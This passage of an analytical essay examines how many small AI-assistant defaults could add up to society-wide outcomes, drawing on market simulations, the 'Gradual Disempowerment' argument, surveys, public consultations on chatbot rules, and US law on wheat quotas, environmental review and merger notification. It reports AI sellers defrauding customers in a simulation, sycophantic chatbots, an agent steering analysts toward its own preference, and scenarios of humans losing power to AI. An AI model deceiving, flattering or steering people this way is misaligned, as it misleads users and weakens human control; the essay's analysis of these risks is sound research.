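The freight market partly corrected itself because trucks fill up. Restaurants and doctors' lists also fill up, so an assistant that sends everyone to one restaurant will soon have to suggest another. But any number of clinics can use the same software library, and any number of people can use the same source or phrase an assistant suggests. These choices lack the capacity limits that did most to spread demand among carriers.

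The simulated carriers also couldn't go out of business. A carrier that had no customers for a month was still there when shippers needed it, unlike the train to Ithaca. If carriers could close, some might have done so before the favourite's high price led any shippers to switch to them. Ezaki and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that closures would lead to failed deliveries instead of higher prices.

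The agreement on day one is an upper bound, however, because all 50 agents had the same instructions apart from a stated priority. Real companies would write their own instructions and have their own contracts.

Prices may also work less well when AI agents respond to them. The freight carriers followed a fixed pricing formula, so the simulation didn't test AI sellers. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) examined double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both propose prices, and found that AI traders came less close than human traders to the price that balances supply and demand. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated sellers who know more than their customers about what the customers need. Over repeated rounds, single sellers attracted the vast majority of AI customers, and the market was more concentrated than in human data. The customers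 seemed to look mostly at price, so sellers got away with widespread fraud.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that choices could add up until people permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why these institutions serve people at all. People steer them openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but the institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than it seems, because nobody has seen a society without it. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A state that lives on taxes from wages has more reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content than one that lived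 on taxes from AI companies' profits would have.

Each step towards that state could make sense to whoever takes it. A company that replaces its clerks with AI cuts its costs, and a competitor that keeps its clerks may go under. Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses to spread as companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the next replacement easier. In the milder version of their scenario, people remain comfortable but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and humanity might die out.

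Like the availability of the train in Kahn's argument, one benefit of employing clerks has no price. An employer pays a clerk for her work, but not for the fact that a state that relies on many clerks has to listen to them. However, a ministry that automates its benefits office makes a large decision, probably after some debate, so small decisions would explain only part of the outcome.

Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude, suggest a way their findings could apply to this scenario. Teams of people and AI might reflect the people's values less faithfully in their work, yet outcompete people working alone because the teams are faster or more capable.

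Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios like this one don't specify the social mechanisms well enough. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but all of them make the problem worse. Jedlička thinks they leave out loops that would slow it, such as strikes, political movements and new laws, and that they assume AI will spread in much the same way under very different governments. He points to the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and the American screenwriters who went on strike partly over AI in 2023.

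Jedlička's examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed. By his own account, the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and argue that pressure in one institution would weaken the others people might use to respond. Jedlička is right that they don't show this would hold against organised opposition, but he admits that he hasn't turned his own list of mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios.

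The freight simulation shows why his point matters. Ratings create a feedback loop that entrenches the favourite, while full trucks and rising prices create loops that spread demand out. Nobody could have worked out which effect would be stronger just by listing the loops, because the answer depended on the rules and varied between runs.

### Which steps a simulation could test

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to simulate the whole process with equations. In the model, governments focus on visible crises, lose the experts who could plan ahead, and hand more decisions to AI. Human capacity falls to a point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with the safeguards others have proposed. But these figures are only as reliable as the rates of decline used in the equations, and the model assumes that a point of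 no return exists.

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) proposes a scale for judging such simulations. A simulation shows how something could happen if it states a falsifiable hypothesis and links its parts to parts of the real world. It needs outside evidence to show that the mechanism is plausible. The table applies this distinction to the main steps of the disempowerment argument.

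| Step | What a simulation could vary | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that replace people drive out those that don't | The savings from AI, and how many customers prefer people | Companies' costs and customers' purchases |
| People who delegate work lose the skill to check it | How often people still do the work themselves | Studies that follow people's skills for years |
| Institutions that need people less serve them less | The share of a state's revenue that comes from wages | Records of states that live on oil and need few workers |
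| Losses in one institution weaken the others | How strongly money influences laws | Records of lobbying and legislation |
| People respond too late | How soon and how strongly they resist | Histories of strikes, boycotts and elections |

Researchers have made the most progress on the loss of skill. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses a simulation to examine whether people can get good results with AI while their own abilities decline, but doesn't estimate how fast this happens in reality. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how a person's reliance on an AI adviser changes as she takes its advice, which puts one of Kulveit and colleagues' loops into equations. Hila uses game theory to analyse a related problem. Each person saves time by accepting an AI's work unchecked, but if everyone does so, shared standards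 of accuracy fall. Norms or institutional rules can prevent this by making people answerable to each other for checking.

The claim that institutions serve people because the institutions need them is harder to test, and the rest of the argument depends on it. Modelers can build any link between a state's revenue and its treatment of citizens into a simulation, so the evidence has to come from history.

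Researchers could simulate resistance by using language models to play the citizens, but Barrie and Törnberg's objection would then be much more serious than in the letter game. The models' training data includes accounts of the machine-breakers, and for newer models it may also include the work of Kulveit and colleagues. Whether a simulated crowd revolts or stays at home, its behavior may reproduce what was in that data.

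## Surveys and consultations: what people say when the whole question is put to them

Language models playing citizens can't show whether real people would reject the combined outcome of many small choices, so researchers have to ask people directly. Kahn only asked himself how much he would pledge for the Ithaca train. An experiment on social media has come closest to asking a large group, with money depending on the answers.

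### Paying for everyone to quit

In the summer of 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024).

Each student chose repeatedly between keeping her account and closing it for a sum of money. If she refused $60 and accepted $80, her price was somewhere in between. A computer then drew an offer at random. If the offer was above her price, she could be the one student at her university who closed her account for that amount. If it was below, she kept the account. Her answers affected whether she got a deal but not the amount, so she had no reason to exaggerate. A student who needed $70 but held out for $150 would miss a $100 offer she would have gladly taken.

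The researchers first asked each student how much she would need to be paid to quit the app while everyone else stayed on it. They then asked how much she would need if they had also offered the other participating students at her university money to quit. Finally, they let her decide whether all the participating students, including her, would quit or nobody would. A student who wanted everyone to quit then had to choose between that and a payment for leaving things as they were. If she turned down $40, having everyone off the app was worth at least $40 to her.

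| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed to quit if the others have offers to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would give up for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would give up money for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The $55 a month in the first row is how much more the average user values being on TikTok than being the only one off it. She would give up $24 to have the whole campus off it. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, being on the app along with everyone else is therefore worth −$24 to her. Being the only one off it is worth −$79, because quitting alone would leave her another $55 worse off. The corresponding figure for Instagram is −$53. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, in which people choose to use a product that they would prefer not to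 exist. When they asked students who wanted to live without the platforms why they still used them, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

Fares understated what the Ithaca train was worth, while the $55 overstates what TikTok is worth, because much of that sum is compensation for being left out. In both cases, each person's choice depends on what everyone else has already done, which no one can change alone.

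The averages don't describe every user. The median Instagram user would have needed to be paid about $10 to agree to everyone quitting, so a little over half of those users weren't in a trap. Non-users felt more strongly than users, and would have paid an average of $65 to get everyone off TikTok and $39 to get everyone off Instagram.

Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part. Those who refused probably valued the apps more, so the figures are a poor guide to students in general. But even among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

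The mass exit was also unlikely to happen. The researchers told students it would go ahead only if two-thirds of their university signed up, and no university came close. But students thought it had about a 45% chance, and those who thought it more likely were no keener to keep the apps. The researchers also asked other students about navigation apps such as Google Maps. These students placed a large positive value on the apps even when the question was about everyone giving them up, so they were not simply hostile to phones.

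A collective exit is harder to arrange than to imagine. After Australia banned young teenagers from social media, about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied, according to a Becker Friedman Institute research brief. Teenagers said they would want two out of three of their peers to comply before they did so themselves (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*), and compliance fell to about 5% two months later. The ban did not create the situation that students in the experiment were pricing, in which everyone around them had left the app.

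### The nearest test with AI

Nobody appears to have asked people the same priced question about AI tools. The closest study is about teenagers' schoolwork. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents in the United States, Canada and Britain how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for a child aged 13 to 18. The study used the same kind of random offer, and about one parent in 100 would receive either the subscription or the money.

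Parents named a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI. The price rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of use. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), which accompanied the study's publication in *PNAS*, reports that the price rose by about $11, or more than 60%, between 20% and 80%.

The researchers then asked whether parents would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI and that all of them learn as before. In the main experiment, with 993 American parents, 44% said yes. Another group first read about a field experiment in which high-school students who practised with unrestricted AI did nearly 20% worse when tested without it. In that group, 57% wanted no student to use AI. But the group was willing to pay about as much for their own child's subscription as the parents who hadn't read about the experiment.

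This is very close to Kahn's story. A parent who has just learned that AI may harm her son's maths still buys it, because refusing would leave him behind his classmates without improving their maths. When the researchers asked parents who favoured a ban why they let their own child use AI, about a fifth mentioned falling behind, the most common kind of reason.

But parents gave up nothing by saying they wanted a ban. The experiment put a price on the subscription but not on a school without AI, so nobody knows whether the 44% would have given up $5 or $500 for one. Only half of the people who were asked a question to check that they understood the payment rule answered it correctly, and the researchers excluded the rest.

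The decision also differed from those an assistant makes. A parent who buys a subscription knows what she is buying and why. The clinic owner feels no pressure to use the same database as other clinics, because she doesn't know which one they use. Routine AI choices are more likely to resemble the Ithaca train, where an option disappears, than TikTok, where people feel they can't leave while others stay.

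*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* did attach consequences to people's choice of an AI default. Participants used chatbots that flattered them to different degrees, without knowing which version they had, then said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. Some of them got what they asked for. They showed no demand for more flattery than the standard version gave, which suggests that companies aren't badly misjudging what individual users like. But each participant was choosing only for herself, as the students did when they put a price on quitting alone. Someone who likes a flattering assistant might still not want her whole town council to use one.

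### Heavy use and unease about the pace

Pollsters ask about the total, but in very general terms. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults surveyed in late September thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. The share who thought it too quick was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the overall share at 63%, with 16% unsure, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one pollster's wording.

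Use has risen at the same time. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on the same panel of respondents as the AP-NORC poll, shows that the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. Daily use rose from 14% to 21%.

If 62% of adults use AI at least occasionally and 64% think it is moving too fast, anywhere from 26% to 62% of adults could be in both groups. The polls don't show where in that range the overlap falls, let alone that people across the country are trapped into using something they wish would stop.

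Suppose many people who use AI also worry about it. A nurse might use a chatbot every day to plan meals, find it useful, and worry about autonomous weapons or her brother's job. These views don't contradict each other, and she isn't trapped, because she would use the chatbot even if nobody else did. She would be trapped only if she used it because others did and would prefer that nobody had it, and nobody asked her whether that was the case. The question about pace also leaves out what she would have to give up for slower progress, such as a better meal planner or a new medicine.

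"Too fast" also covers many complaints. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. These are large questions that politicians already discuss, and they have little to do with which product an assistant lists first. Many respondents also lacked faith in the people who might slow AI down, as 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

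More specific surveys also find growing resistance. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey about seven uses of AI, such as hiring, deciding whether to release prisoners and detecting fake news. The share of answers rating a use "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and average acceptance fell for five of the seven uses. People were least tolerant of AI in decisions with serious consequences for one person. Surveys like this do not cover defaults that have a small effect on everyone.

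### What developers and governments have asked

Some consultations have gone further and asked people how AI systems should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot in a project called *Collective Constitutional AI*. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The team turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, and found that about half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the system accessible to people with disabilities.

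Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on language and maths, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic didn't adopt the public's whole constitution, but it later added a principle on disability from the project to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This was a small but real change that began with ordinary people, though everyone consulted lived in one country.

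OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies according to the company's Model Spec and compared the two sets of rankings.

People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time, most often on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

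The 80% measures how often people agreed with OpenAI's rules, and people can agree with a rule more often than they agree with each other. If every question offered two replies and people departed from the rule independently, two people would agree 68% of the time, either because both followed the rule (0.8 × 0.8) or because both departed from it (0.2 × 0.2). The ranking model was also trained on earlier human preference data, so some of its agreement with the participants may come from that training and not from the text of the Spec.

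OpenAI had both a model and a researcher look through the disagreements and propose new wording. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect hints of suicidal intent, a preference the model missed. Staff then adopted some proposals, put off others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or practicality. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, says the update concerned political content. One reason OpenAI gives for caution is that looser rules might allow manipulation on a huge scale, which nobody could see from a single reply.

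Neither company ran a collective procedure as defined here, because the people affected didn't decide anything. OpenAI didn't show its participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that a process with many automated steps may not provide enough legitimacy. In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues introduced *CoVal*, a follow-up dataset that pairs contested requests with written criteria for a good reply. Outsiders can now examine why a crowd preferred one reply to another, though each judgment is still about one reply.

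Taiwan's government has come closer to a collective procedure. Its digital ministry worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on "alignment assemblies". In March 2024 the ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, and about 450 of the people who volunteered met online in small groups to discuss false information and AI-made scam adverts. They broadly supported making large platforms responsible for the adverts they carry. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires platforms to verify who is advertising. The assembly's influence on the law is hard to judge because scam adverts were already a political issue.

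The participants in Taiwan talked to each other before giving an opinion, and their advice went to people who could make rules binding on every company. But they were discussing an abuse that many of them had already seen on their phones, not an AI assistant's defaults, and no AI developer had to change its defaults as a result.

### How far people agree

A consultation can settle a default only if people's answers show a shared preference. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, examined what 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote when an earlier survey asked them to instruct an AI system in their own words. They sorted the answers by the values mentioned and found truthfulness in 49% of them. Friendliness and helpfulness came next at 23%, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22% each.

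These numbers are easy to misread as disagreement. People wrote about 40 words each, and someone who asks for accuracy but doesn't mention politeness isn't asking for rudeness. Sorting the answers also depended partly on judgment, since two people who did it separately agreed only moderately. Cases where people asked for opposite things are better evidence of disagreement.

| What the answers mention | Want it | Mixed | Don't want it |
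|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that seems human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on what an AI will say | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| An AI that influences people or takes sides | 12 | 5 | 265 |

No single default could satisfy both the person who wants to feel she is talking to a real person and the one who finds that "very creepy". People who ask for the same thing may also mean different things by it. By truth, some meant expert consensus with sources, some meant having every side presented so that they could decide, and some meant facts that were unpopular or that they thought others were censoring. An assistant asked about a disputed medical claim would disappoint at least one of these groups.

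Opinion is far less divided in the last row of the table. Of the people who raised the subject, 94% didn't want an AI that pushes its own views or is biased, and many said the decision should stay with the person. This is hard to reconcile with the trial in which analysts followed an agent's randomly chosen preference 86% of the time and mostly felt that the work was their own. People who object to being steered may not recognise it when it happens.

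Many respondents distinguished between what an AI should do on its own and what it should do on request, using phrases such as "unless otherwise asked". They wanted particular defaults that they could override. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that the paired comparisons used in RLHF can't record this distinction.

Disagreement also complicates the idea of a tyranny, which implies an outcome that people in general would reject. If 57% of those with a view want an assistant to seem human and a third don't, only a minority would reject a human-like default, as with the residents who lost the vote on the railway levy. OpenAI says its work points towards several defaults for different sets of values, which would help the minority if its members know they can choose.

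### Answers that cost nothing, and questions nobody asks

Economists often dismiss surveys because respondents have nothing at stake when they answer. The social media study allows a rough check, since the same students answered questions with and without stakes. When nothing was at stake, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it. When the researchers offered a choice that might be carried out, 60% would have given up money for everyone to quit. For Instagram, the order was reversed, with 57% saying they would prefer a world without it and 46% willing to give up money.

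One question was about the whole world permanently, and the other was about one campus for four weeks. But the differences between the free and costly answers went in opposite directions, so the free answers weren't simply exaggerated versions of the costly ones. A pollster therefore couldn't correct a survey on AI by subtracting a fixed amount from the result. A free answer from the parents, or from the 64% who think AI is moving too fast, is evidence that they are uneasy, but not of how much they would give up to change things.

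The people who write a survey's questions also shape its answers. OpenAI picked requests on which people were likely to differ, and used a model to write the replies. Participants could write down their own standards for a good reply, but they couldn't say that the company should have asked about something else. OpenAI lists this among the limits of the exercise, and adds that people judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing what it might harm elsewhere. Kahn had complained that shoppers' choices are narrow in the same way.

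Choosing contested requests is a sensible way to find out where people's values differ, but it steers the consultation away from the defaults that matter most to Kahn's argument. Few people have strong feelings about whether a booking site should ask for a deposit, so that question wouldn't be included, even if it affected more people than any of the political questions that were.

Leaving the question open doesn't solve this, because people can't ask for a say on a default they have never noticed. The 1,500 people who could write whatever they liked mostly mentioned accuracy, manners and safety. Only 41 mentioned privacy, and nine raised anything the researchers classed as economic.

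A developer could instead choose the questions by volume. It could find the choices that users most often leave open and describe the overall result of each to a panel. The panel would hear that one assistant now adds a booking deposit to 70% of new clinic sites, what clinics save, and which patients stop coming, rather than compare two versions of a booking form. Most people would have no opinion beforehand, so they would need time and information from more than one side.

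Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose something like this for personal data in *From Clicks to Consensus*. People now click through hundreds of privacy notices that few of them read, and the harm from each piece of data seems small until someone combines the pieces. Kyi and colleagues would replace some of the clicking with randomly chosen assemblies, which would hear from companies and critics and then decide whether to consent for everyone, and on what conditions. They have designed the assemblies but not run one. An assembly could also vote away something a few people need badly, as in the vote on the railway levy.

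Researchers could use a priced question to measure how badly patients need receptionists. They could offer a patient either $20 or a year in which a receptionist answers the telephone at every clinic in her town, then raise or lower the sum until she changed her mind. For the offer to be real, they would have to pay some clinics to keep their receptionists before the clinics let them go.

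## Institutional records: attempts to review the total

A government could count how many clinics have stopped answering the phone without knowing what any patient would pay for a receptionist. But most official reviews examine only decisions that are large in themselves, such as a new motorway, and leave out small ones to save everyone's time. An outcome made up entirely of small decisions is therefore not reviewed. American law has dealt with this problem in regulating wheat, the environment and company mergers, with very different results.

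### One farmer's wheat

Roscoe Filburn kept dairy cows and poultry on a small farm in Ohio. He also grew some wheat to sell, feed his animals, make flour and sow again. The government allotted him 11.1 acres of wheat for 1941. He sowed 23, harvested 239 bushels from the extra land, and faced a penalty of $117.11. He argued that Congress could regulate trade between the states, but not wheat that a farmer used at home.

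The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). The quotas kept the price of wheat up by limiting supply, and a farmer who feeds his own wheat to his hens doesn't buy any. Filburn's 239 bushels could not have moved the price. But if 100,000 farmers had done the same, demand would have fallen by nearly 24 million bushels. The Court reasoned that his effect on demand might be trivial by itself but, "taken together with that of many others similarly situated, is far from trivial".

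The wheat law also tied its quotas to a total. Each year the Secretary of Agriculture compared the national supply with a normal year's consumption and exports. Compulsory quotas applied only if supply was more than 35% above that level, and the growers subject to them then voted. If more than a third of the voters objected, the Secretary had to suspend the quotas. In May 1941, 81% voted in favour. Farms with 15 acres of wheat or less were exempt.

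Filburn's neighbours thus decided the whole question as a group, which Kahn's travellers never did, but people who bought bread had no vote. In 1941 farmers who cooperated with the programme received about $1.16 a bushel, when the world price was 40 cents. The Court declined to judge whether the plan was wise or fair. It held only that Congress may regulate a small act because of the combined effect of many such acts.

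### Rules on cumulative effects

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead, but doesn't stop them from approving harmful ones. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that advises the president, issued rules on how to do these studies. As worded in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010), the rules covered "individually minor but collectively significant actions", whoever carried them out. An agency deciding whether to let someone fill one more plot of marsh would have to consider it together with the plots already lost and those likely to follow.

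This covered the kind of loss that Odum described in the marshes, and a later handbook by the Council on Environmental Quality quotes his phrase "the tyranny of small decisions". The handbook also shows why reviewing the total is hard, since the decisions of more than 400 federal, state and local agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. Odum was pessimistic four years after the rules came out. He thought that higher agencies often became tangled in their own red tape and left decisions to lower levels "by default".

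The rules were easy to remove. The council repealed the definition of cumulative impact in 2020, under President Trump, and restored it in 2022, under President Biden. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order that had required the council to issue binding rules. The council withdrew all the rules through an interim rule issued that February and effective in April. It made the withdrawal final in January 2026.

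In *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the Council on Environmental Quality explains that it has no authority to bind other agencies without the order. The council received about 108,000 submissions, roughly 90,000 of them form letters. It described the harms opponents predicted as speculative and said it had no discretion to keep the rules in any case.

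Agencies now write their own procedures. ESA (2025), an environmental consultancy, concluded that neither the current statute nor the council's February 2025 memo requires an analysis of cumulative effects. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2025) found that several departments, including Energy, Defense and the Interior, have moved much of their procedure into guidance that they say lacks the force of law. Agencies can still add up small effects, but no government-wide rule requires them to.

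The Supreme Court narrowed the statute itself in May 2025. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a proposed 88-mile railway linking the oil-rich Uinta Basin in Utah to the national network. A lower court had faulted the federal rail regulator for not studying enough of the drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Court reversed that ruling 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of the case, the regulator did not have to consider projects separate from the railway in time or place.

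The case was about oil wells and refineries rather than a series of similar small projects. But the ruling makes it easier for agencies to leave accumulated harm out of their reviews, because that harm comes mostly from projects that other people carry out in other places and years. Justice Kavanaugh pointed out that the separate projects were outside the regulator's authority. That is a good reason for the regulator not to decide about them, but it may leave nobody weighing the total.

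There is some evidence that review had become slow and expensive. The railway's impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, according to Good Morning America. The council found in 2020 that impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 had taken four and a half years on average. Kavanaugh wrote that fear of lawsuits pushed agencies into ever longer studies, so fewer projects were built, and at higher cost. These figures cover whole reviews, mostly of large projects, so they don't show how much of the delay came from adding up small effects, or what the country would have lost without that work.

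### When fewer mergers needed reporting

Company mergers offer a better test, because the United States suddenly stopped reviewing many of them. Since 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size have had to notify the government and wait before closing the deal. Congress raised the threshold from roughly $10–15 million to $50 million, effective February 2001. The legal standard didn't change, so the authorities could still challenge a harmful merger of any size if they found out about it.

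In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used this change as a natural experiment, comparing mergers newly exempt from notification with larger ones that companies still had to report. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) gives the yearly averages.

| | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| **Newly exempt size** | | |
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 |
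| Investigations | 160 | 12 |
| **Never exempt size** | | |
| Mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Notifications | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations | 286 | 250 |

Before the change, the authorities investigated about one in 13 mergers of the newly exempt size, and afterwards about one in 130. For the larger mergers, the rate stayed at roughly one in five.

The number of mergers fell in both groups, so the table doesn't show whether companies took advantage of the exemption. Wollmann therefore compared mergers between companies in the same industry, which have the most to fear from an investigation, with all other mergers. With deals above $150 million left out, same-industry mergers rose relative to other mergers by 293 a year in the newly exempt group and by 58 a year in the never-exempt group. The difference, 235 a year, is his estimate of the effect of the new threshold. With the large deals included,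 the estimate is 324.

Most of the lost protection thus came from deals that companies would not have attempted if they had expected a review. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), Wollmann added deals whose price was never made public, about 60% of the total, and concluded that earlier estimates had missed more than half of the consolidation.

None of this proves that the extra mergers did harm. *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) objected that two firms can share an industry code without competing, because most codes cover far more than one market. Companies might also have bought more small firms because doing so had become cheaper. Wollmann had acknowledged that his results didn't favour one threshold over another.

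Wollmann has since studied dialysis, where harm is easier to measure. Kidney patients need treatment several times a week, so they use a clinic nearby. Medicare sets most prices, so clinics compete on quality. An area's only two clinics may be worth $3–5 million each. *How to Get Away with Merger* examines about 4,000 changes of ownership between 1996 and 2017, of which companies had to report only half. When a reported deal would have left a market highly concentrated, the authorities made the buyer sell clinics in close to 90% of cases. They almost never did so for similar deals that were exempt from reporting. After exempt deals that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%.

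Using a model of the industry, he estimated that requiring notice of every dialysis deal would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits, mostly from longer lives, and cost the government $10 million. The estimate leaves out companies' paperwork costs, and other industries may differ, but the gap is so large that the benefits could exceed the costs even if the estimate is well off.

### What a rule for AI defaults would need

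The three schemes treat the total differently. The wheat law used a measure of national supply to regulate individual farms. The environmental rules required anyone considering one project to take the others into account. Under the merger law, review depends only on the size of each deal, so a company can buy up a local market one clinic at a time. A rule for AI defaults would need the same basic parts as these schemes.

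| | Wheat quotas | 1978 environmental rules | Merger notification | AI defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Acres and bushels | Effects on a place | One deal | One kind of choice that users leave open |
| Who holds the data | Agriculture Department | Many agencies and owners | The merging companies | AI developers |
| Threshold | National supply 35% above normal | A "significant" effect | Value of the deal | Share of all such choices that go the same way |
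| Who receives the question | Secretary, then growers by vote | The agency considering the project | Competition authorities | A regulator, then a panel or legislature |

A regulator would have to decide which choices to count together. One kind of open choice might be "new websites that take payments, where the user named no payment service". If the regulator counted all software together, an assistant could pick one payment service 98% of the time without the total showing it. If it counted every form field separately, it would have thousands of categories and no time to review them. Stapp's complaint about industry codes shows how much the results depend on how officials define the categories.

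Developers could count open choices with tools like Anthropic's Clio, but not the choices made by downloaded copies of their models. A regulator might have to demand the figures from them. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two American competition authorities, ordered the five largest technology companies to disclose ten years of acquisitions, and found more than 1,000 that they had not reported.

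**The threshold.** If the threshold applied to each company separately, it would repeat the weakness of the merger law. Five developers could each settle the choice of library for 9% of new websites and all favour the same one. Together they would decide 45% of the market, but none would reach a 10% threshold. It would be better to add them up. Let s be the share of new websites that go through a developer's assistant and a the share of those for which it picks a given library. The total is the sum of s × a over all developers. With three developers it might be

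(0.2 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.29,

which would pass a threshold of 25%.

Calculating this sum doesn't require knowing what the owners would have chosen themselves, which is hard to establish. A sum above the threshold wouldn't show that anything is wrong, but it would oblige somebody to ask whether something is. Companies might try to stay below the threshold, for example by splitting one kind of choice into two. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes a study which found that firms successfully structure mergers to avoid scrutiny, and that prices rise afterwards.

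A regulator could collect the figures and then put the question to a vote or a panel. Growers voted on wheat because the law gave them the vote. A panel on clinic deposits would have to include patients, most of whom never used the assistant that added the fee. The rule should also rest on a statute, since a president ended the environmental rules by revoking an executive order.

### The EU's definition of systemic risk

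The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates some models because of their effects on society. It defines *systemic risk* as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies that provide such models have to assess and reduce these risks.

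Accumulated effects could fit this wording, because it mentions reach and doesn't require the harm to come from any single conversation. If one model's default pushed most European clinics towards the same database company, a lawyer could argue that this was a significant impact on the market.

But the argument has weak points. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and a preference for one database has little to do with how capable a model is. A much weaker model with a hundred million users could have the same preference. Each company also assesses its own models, so five companies whose models share a preference could each report a modest effect. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological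 and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must look for other risks too, but they don't have to count defaults.

The usual tests would not fill the gap. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that evaluations mostly examine models by themselves and can miss problems that appear only when many people use assistants across a society. They recommend research on society-wide effects, where an accumulated outcome would show up.

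### A coding assistant's usual library

Suppose a coding assistant nearly always uses library A for calendars, and its volunteer-maintained rival, B, is losing users. The four conditions for serious harm were a threshold or lasting loss, no single decisive choice, losses greater than the gains, and nobody looking at the total.

If too few people use B, its volunteers may stop maintaining it. Its code stays public, so someone else can pick it up later, which makes the loss easier to reverse than the sale of a railway's locomotives. But the people who understood the code may have moved on, and existing sites that use B may stop getting security fixes. No single website owner's choice matters by itself, but the developer's choice of default does.

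It is far from clear that the losses exceed the gains. More people find and fix mistakes in a popular library, and programmers who know it can work on any clinic's site that uses it. A flaw in A would affect all its users at once, but this is worse only if simultaneous failures cost more than separate ones, for example because patients can't book at a nearby clinic either. If any library has a 2% chance each year of a flaw that costs each of its users $2,000, the expected cost is $40 a year per clinic, whether or not they all use the same one.

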